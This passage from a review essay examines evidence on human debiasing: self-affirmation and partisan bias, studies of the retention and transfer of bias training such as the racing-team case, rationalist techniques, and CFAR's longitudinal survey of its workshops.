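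The warm-feelings account does not easily explain some of the earlier results. In the studies published in 2000, the benefit did not depend on which value a student wrote about, and in one study it came from praise for a test score. Those results fit better with the idea that affirmation gives people a broader view of themselves, in which the threatened belief is only one part of who they are, though it need not become less important to them. In the 2007 experiment on foreign policy, affirmed patriots who had been thinking about their convictions rated the problems of the Middle East as *more* important than threatened patriots did (7.22 against 5.87). Perhaps they could take the issue more seriously because less of their self-worth depended on being right about it. Still, writing about a close friendship could raise self-regard, arouse warm feelings and broaden a person's view of herself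 at once, so the usual task is poorly suited to telling these explanations apart.

Affirmation may also make the discomfort of being wrong easier to bear, but recent Danish research casts doubt on how much that discomfort matters. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes three studies in which Filip Kiil surveyed more than 4,100 voters about immigration. In the first, participants were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a factual claim that suited their politics than one that didn't. In the second, a short audio exercise made people more accepting of unpleasant feelings but no more willing to believe unwelcome facts, even though the facts came from the national statistics office. Kiil did not test self-affirmation, and a threat to self-worth may involve more than unpleasant feelings. But his results make it less likely that affirmation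 could correct political beliefs just by easing discomfort.

Timing matters whichever explanation is right. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* reports four experiments in which affirmation before threatening feedback made people less defensive. Affirmation afterwards helped only if they had not yet reached a defensive conclusion. This would explain why affirmation worked in the abortion study, where students wrote about their values after reading the debate but before rating the debaters. Accountability, similarly, mainly helps people who have not yet committed themselves.

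### Eleven political studies with little effect

Reviews by Sherman and Cohen in 2006 and 2014 helped establish the view that affirmation reduces partisan bias. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) then combined eleven experiments by eight research teams and found that affirmation had almost no effect. The experiments covered conspiracy theories, hostility towards the other party, trust in news and beliefs about matters such as climate change.

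Self-affirmation theory predicts a benefit only for people who feel threatened, because others have nothing to defend. Lyons and colleagues therefore focused on whether affirmation had a different effect on the people a topic was likely to threaten, such as strong partisans. They scaled every outcome from 0 to 1 and estimated how much affirmation changed its link with partisanship or a similar trait. In most of the studies, a negative estimate would mean that affirmation reduced bias. The pooled estimate was 0.01 across the unpublished studies (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.020) and 0.00 across all eleven studies (−0.011 to 0.006). Taken at face value, these intervals rule out a reduction in bias of much more than one hundredth of the scale.

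Defenders of affirmation can reply that these were not close replications of the earlier experiments. Five of the eleven studies gave participants an affirmation or control task and then asked for their opinions without showing them any information, so there was no new evidence to resist. Lyons and colleagues argue that political questions alone can threaten strong partisans, but that is a weaker threat than a report that attacks one's beliefs. These five studies include the two largest of the eleven, with 3,799 and 1,345 people, which contribute much of the precision of the pooled estimate.

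The other six did present information, and they yielded eleven estimates:

| Topic | People | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for mining spills | 130 | −0.04 | −0.22 to 0.14 |
| Risks of biofuels | 274 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Insurgent attacks in Iraq | 525 | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| Job growth, by approval of Obama | 247 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Job growth, by concern about the economy | 247 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
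| News calling climate change a hoax | 235 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| News calling climate change real | 220 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Human role in warming, after a text | 122 | −0.05 | −0.38 to 0.28 |
| Human role in warming, after a graph | 122 | −0.31 | −0.62 to −0.01 |
| Temperature trend, after a text | 122 | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.13 |
| Temperature trend, after a graph | 121 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.10 |

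Only one interval excludes zero, and eleven independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one such result even if affirmation did nothing. Weighted by precision, the estimates average almost exactly zero, with a margin of roughly 0.03 either way, or somewhat more because several come from the same people. The extra attitude change in the second experiment of 2000 was about 0.11 of the scale. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but an effect that large should probably have shown up. The reply therefore explains why the pooled interval is too narrow, but it doesn't restore support for the original finding.

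Lyons and colleagues may have biased their result towards zero by asking for unpublished "file drawer" experiments whatever the findings, since researchers are more likely to leave an experiment unpublished if it found nothing. The published literature probably has the opposite bias. Most of the earlier political experiments were small, and the conditions under which affirmation helped varied from one to the next. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010), for instance, had only 110 participants when they tested whether affirmation would make Democrats and Republicans more favourable to the other party's candidate around the 2008 election. Three later experiments on approval of Barack Obama produced *p*-values of .050, .047 and .043, all suspiciously close to the 5% threshold. The best evidence that affirmation has an effect is a pair of studies by Carnahan and colleagues (2018), with 301 and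 509 people, in which it influenced how well corrections worked on education policy and genetically modified food.

### Health messages and school grades

Affirmation has better support where the evidence concerns people's own health. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) showed sexually active students a video about their risk of HIV. Afterwards, 50% of those who had completed an affirmation bought condoms, compared with 25% of the rest. A meta-analysis, *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, found small average effects on acceptance of health messages (*d* = 0.17, interval 0.03 to 0.31), intentions to change (0.14) and behaviour (0.32). The effect on behaviour is the largest of the three, which is odd if affirmation changes behaviour by making people accept the message. Affirmation may also help people act on advice they already believed.

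Trials in schools are the main evidence that the effects of self-affirmation can last. Columbia University's *Closing opportunity gaps, fostering belonging, building trust in classrooms and workplaces*, a summary by researchers who ran some of the trials, reports that writing about values improved the grades of African American middle-school students and that the benefit was still present two years later. Larger replications have had mixed results. Lyons and colleagues cite Hanselman and colleagues (2017) as a sign that the effect is fragile, and Borman and colleagues (2018) as evidence to the contrary. Borman and colleagues, who studied a whole school district, attribute the benefits to the school's circumstances, how seriously students took the exercise, and time. These trials measured grades and addressed the threat from stereotypes and repeated evaluation, so even a lasting improvement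 would not show that students had become more open to evidence against their beliefs.

Newer research has also studied outcomes other than openness to evidence. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) combines 129 tests from 67 publications, but it measures how people feel and function, so we can learn little from it about how fairly they judge an unwelcome study.

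## Durability, transfer and use in rationalist training

For all three methods, most experiments measured people's judgment in the same session as the prompt, the audience or the writing task. To help people reason better in ordinary life, the improvement has to last and to appear when no experimenter is around. Retention is the persistence of an intervention's effect over time. Near transfer is the use of a trained skill on problems much like those in the training. Far transfer is its use on a different kind of problem, outside the training setting and without a prompt.

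A prompt given just before a judgment can't show whether a debiasing technique lasts or transfers, because no time has passed, the problem is the one the prompt was about, and the person has just been reminded. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is asked how she would have rated a study if it had found the opposite, and she then rates it more fairly. This shows that she can follow the instruction. Retention would mean still asking herself the question two months later, and near transfer would mean asking it about studies of gun control. Far transfer would mean asking it, unprompted, about a surveyor's report on a house she badly wanted to buy. Research on accountability and self-affirmation has the same problem. Forecasters in the ten-month tournament were accountable throughout, and the school trials of affirmation measured grades rather than motivated reasoning.

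### How much evidence there is

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched four databases for experiments on debiasing that had measured either retention after at least 14 days or far transfer. They counted far transfer only if participants behaved differently in a realistic situation without knowing that anyone was testing them. Only 12 studies qualified. All of them measured retention, none after more than 12 weeks, and one also measured far transfer. Most of the studies found that some improvement lasted, and games usually did better than videos. But the studies overlapped heavily in their methods and the biases they covered, and Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

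There is even less evidence on motivated reasoning. The 12 studies covered 14 biases, and none was defined in terms of what a person wants to be true. Ten of the experiments covered confirmation bias, mostly as a fault in how people test a hypothesis. The search also required "debiasing" or "bias mitigation" in the title or abstract, so it would have missed studies of accountability or self-affirmation that used neither term there.

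A later meta-analysis includes more trials but less evidence on durability. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The 41 trials they could combine showed an average improvement of *g* = 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may well be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the learning transfers beyond the classroom.

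### Games and videos

The best-known training programme began as a project for US intelligence agencies. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues randomly assigned people either to play a detective game for about an hour or to watch a half-hour video. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out particular biases. After each level they see how biased their decisions were, learn ways to do better and, for some of the biases, practise on new problems.

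The video and the game both taught several strategies. One was to consider alternatives, including other explanations, other possible outcomes and evidence against one's view. Both also covered base rates (how common something is to begin with), and the game added rules of logic, statistics and experimental method. Even a large effect would therefore be weak evidence about "consider the opposite" on its own.

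The game's effect on confirmation bias was large at first but had roughly halved after eight weeks, from *d* = 1.09 to 0.58. The video's effect was smaller and fell from 0.38 to 0.26. A second experiment, on biases such as anchoring, found effects that lasted 12 weeks.

These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and neither experiment had an untrained group. Practice at the tests probably explains part of the gain. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it, although the games reduced bias more. Practice is less likely to explain the game's advantage over the video in the 2015 experiments, because both groups took the same tests.

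Morewedge and colleagues also tested for near transfer, using six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game had taught. After eight weeks, players had improved by 0.24 on the taught forms and by 0.65 on the others. The lesson may have generalised, but if players were just getting better at the tests, we would also expect them to improve at least as much on the untaught forms.

One of the problems shows how little this has to do with motivated reasoning. A cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour has turned out well, and someone thinks the honey is the reason. Many people would test this by keeping the honey and changing the other ingredients, but a better test is to replace the honey and keep everything else the same. Choosing the first test is a mistake, but hardly anyone has a motive to believe that the honey made the cake good.

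### The racing team

The only study of far transfer, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), used the same detective game. The researchers offered it to graduate students at a French business school. Some students played it before working on a business case in class, and others played it afterward. Nobody told them that the training and the class were connected, and different staff ran each.

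In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The engine has failed in some earlier races, but the potential rewards favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures on days when the engine failed, with no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Students must compare the two to see that failure is almost certain in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

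Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. This is a fall of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the starting value. The abstract that the publisher now displays, under the title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, correctly gives the reduction as 19%. The accepted manuscript gives 29%, as does *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news item from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. The lower figure makes the effect look about a third smaller but doesn't change the underlying result. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer, and therefore called it low.

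The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .022), but plausible values range widely, from roughly 2 to 24 percentage points. Students also chose their own training dates, so those who trained early may have differed from the rest. To address this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within a few days before or after the case. The effect was larger among those who trained within three days of it, with 48.0% against 72.7% choosing to race, though this group had only 94 students.

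The evidence for retention is weaker. Students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier chose to race 63.2% of the time, against 56.8% for those who had trained within 11 days. That difference could easily be chance, and the paper treats this as a sign that the effect lasted. But the long-delay group had only 57 students, and the nine-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be chance.

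Trained students wrote down only slightly more reasons against racing (1.23 on average, compared with 1.08, not a reliable difference), although "consider the opposite" is supposed to work by bringing such reasons to mind. Their reasons for racing fell more clearly, from 2.07 to 1.45. Nor did they pay noticeably more attention to temperature, the fact that should have decided the matter. Perhaps the training made them less eager to build a case for racing without making them better at finding the case against it. They may also have just become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for how confident students were in their decision, but students can be confident in a cautious decision.

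The study measured confirmation bias but comes a little closer to motivated reasoning than the cake does, because the rewards gave students some reason to hope that the engine would hold. Still, it was a classroom exercise, so nobody's money or reputation depended on the race.

### Analysts and undergraduates

Brittain and Sitkin wrote the racing case as a teaching exercise in 1988. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the case and a 15-minute lecture to train 116 master's students and 56 analysts who had worked on one European country's national risk assessment. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about floods and terrorism as well as on everyday ones. However, the experiment had no untrained group, and it can't show retention because everyone took the second test in the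 same session as the training. The questions were again about how to test a hypothesis, so they didn't capture the stake that an analyst may have in the answer, for example after spending a year warning of a flood.

The longest follow-up comes from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule through an easy case that almost everyone gets right. For opportunity costs, the case was someone who opens one of three envelopes, finds five dollars and keeps it without looking in the other two. Once students had agreed to the rule, they spent the rest of the term applying it to harder cases, and the teacher reminded them of the easy one whenever they made a mistake.

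The tests asked how much reason some facts gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). For the four rules below, a low score was correct. The averages are for the 28 trained and 66 untrained students who answered again 16 months later:

| Rule | Trained: before | End of term | 16 months | Untrained: before | End of term | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation is not enough to show causation | 4.54 | 2.32 | 3.39 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 4.98 |
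| Extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.75 | 2.04 | 3.18 | 4.75 | 4.86 | 4.25 |
| Ignore costs that can't be recovered | 4.79 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 5.59 | 5.38 | 4.17 |
| Compare an option with its alternatives | 5.50 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 5.29 | 5.45 | 4.95 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects of *d* = 0.83 to 1.06, but these combine all three tests, including the one at the end of term. At 16 months alone, the gap between the groups ranged from about 0.6 standard deviations for extreme results to 1.5 for comparing alternatives. These effects are unusually large for debiasing. A fifth rule, on the gambler's fallacy, showed no benefit, probably because most students already got the question right.

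The study also included two arguments that deserved to be believed, to check whether trained students had just learned to reject everything. On the whole they had not, although they were slightly more sceptical of these arguments too. Few experiments on considering the opposite have checked for this.

Students had chosen their own classes, and about three-quarters of each group did not answer the final survey. The last test used new questions in the same format, and the students' former teacher helped send it. The results are still good evidence of retention and near transfer, but not evidence about motivated reasoning, because the questions concerned matters such as a crime law in Moldova, on which few American undergraduates have strong feelings. The course did use capital punishment as a practice topic, and it would be useful to know whether students applied the rule about causation to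 studies they disliked.

### What rationalists have taken from the research

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning, often to work on large problems. It grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began posting in 2006, and the website LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. Rationalists read a lot of psychology, but their practices may resemble laboratory techniques without having come from them.

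Yudkowsky's essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) draws on experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who reported that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to some biases because they had more ammunition against arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky warned that people can use knowledge of biases in the same way. Someone who has learned about overconfidence can dismiss any expert who disagrees with her as overconfident, without ever asking whether she is overconfident herself. He recommended teaching people about motivated scepticism before anything they could use against an opponent.

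The training experiments support part of this. In the first of the 2015 experiments, the video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases, but the game reduced their biases more. Knowing the names of biases is evidently different from being less biased. The video viewers still improved, though, so the knowledge did them no visible harm. Yudkowsky's worry was about arguments with opponents, which the tests did not include.

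The closest match to "consider the opposite" is the "selective skeptic test" in Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). The test is to ask how credible a piece of evidence would seem if it supported the other side, which is practically the instruction from the 1984 experiments. Galef describes using it on herself. She had looked for and found flaws in the method of a study that contradicted her book's argument. She then realised that she would probably have cited the same study if it had agreed with her, and went back to check the studies she was relying on.

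Her other tests change something else that shouldn't matter. In one, you ask whether you would judge a politician the same way if he belonged to the other party, and in another, whether you would still hold an opinion if your friends dropped it. The tests closely resemble the psychologists' technique, but that doesn't establish where she got them. Readers of the book have to remember a test when they least want to use it. This is far transfer, which the 1984 experiments did not test.

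Public predictions and bets resemble accountability for outcomes, which produced the more accurate forecasts in the 2017 tournament study. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published lists of predictions with probabilities for several years and scored them at the end of each year. A bet adds money and an opponent who is looking for mistakes. But the practice comes at least as much from economics, where Hanson was arguing for betting markets on scientific questions in the 1990s. Tetlock's model also suggests that announcing a prediction is risky, because it gives the person a reason to defend it until the question resolves.

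Some rationalist advice loosely resembles self-affirmation. In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), which rationalists often cite, Paul Graham advises people to let as few beliefs as possible become part of who they are. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests imagining in detail how you would cope if an unwelcome claim were true, before deciding whether it is. Like affirmation, both techniques are meant to make evidence less threatening. But neither involves thinking about an unrelated source of self-worth, the distinctive part of Steele's theory, so experiments on affirmation don't show whether they work. The Danish research, in which easing discomfort did not correct beliefs, is some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's technique.

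Ideas have occasionally travelled the other way. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on biases in judging global risks.

### CFAR's study of its own workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that Galef co-founded in 2012, has taught rationality in workshops lasting several days. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a report by the CFAR researcher Keys, compared participants' survey answers shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The report documents some borrowing from areas of psychology other than debiasing. The workshops taught implementation intentions (plans of the form "when this happens, I will do that"), and their approach to emotions drew on research into how people regulate them.

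Some of the changes, in standard deviations, were:

| Measure | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective habits when working on projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
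| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases and self-improvement | 0.02 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |

The study provides almost no evidence on whether the workshop reduced bias. Keys gave each bias question to half the participants before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw one twice, but this left too few answers to draw conclusions. Participants showed no significant bias in calibration, anchoring or framing before the workshop, so there was no clear bias to reduce. On the logic puzzle, 34% answered correctly before and 43% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Keys did not ask participants to judge evidence against something they believed, and says that the accuracy of people's beliefs was not a focus of the study.

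The obvious objection is the lack of a control group. CFAR replied that a randomised control group would have required finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, which was expensive and would have made the sample much smaller. It had run a small randomised trial in 2012 but did not publish it promptly because it considered the trial underpowered, a decision it later called a mistake. When readers suggested comparing attendees with people who had wanted to come but couldn't, CFAR answered that it would not have found enough of them.

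Keys instead argues that the changes are unlikely to have happened anyway. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, but he found a rise of 0.24. People who answered the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six, which counts against steady improvement from other causes. These points are reasonable, but they don't address the possibility that people signed up when they felt stuck and would have recovered within months anyway. Keys's main evidence against this is that CFAR's staff thought participants tended to arrive at a slightly high point in their lives.

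He is more open about the weakness of self-report. The workshop teaches people that they should plan for obstacles and have emotions that serve their goals, so they may have learned which answers sound best. This problem affects the two largest changes in the table.

CFAR's next published evaluation moved further from measuring reasoning. In 2016 it surveyed its alumni, and its own staff judged that the careers of 18% of respondents now seemed likely to do substantially more good, partly because of CFAR.
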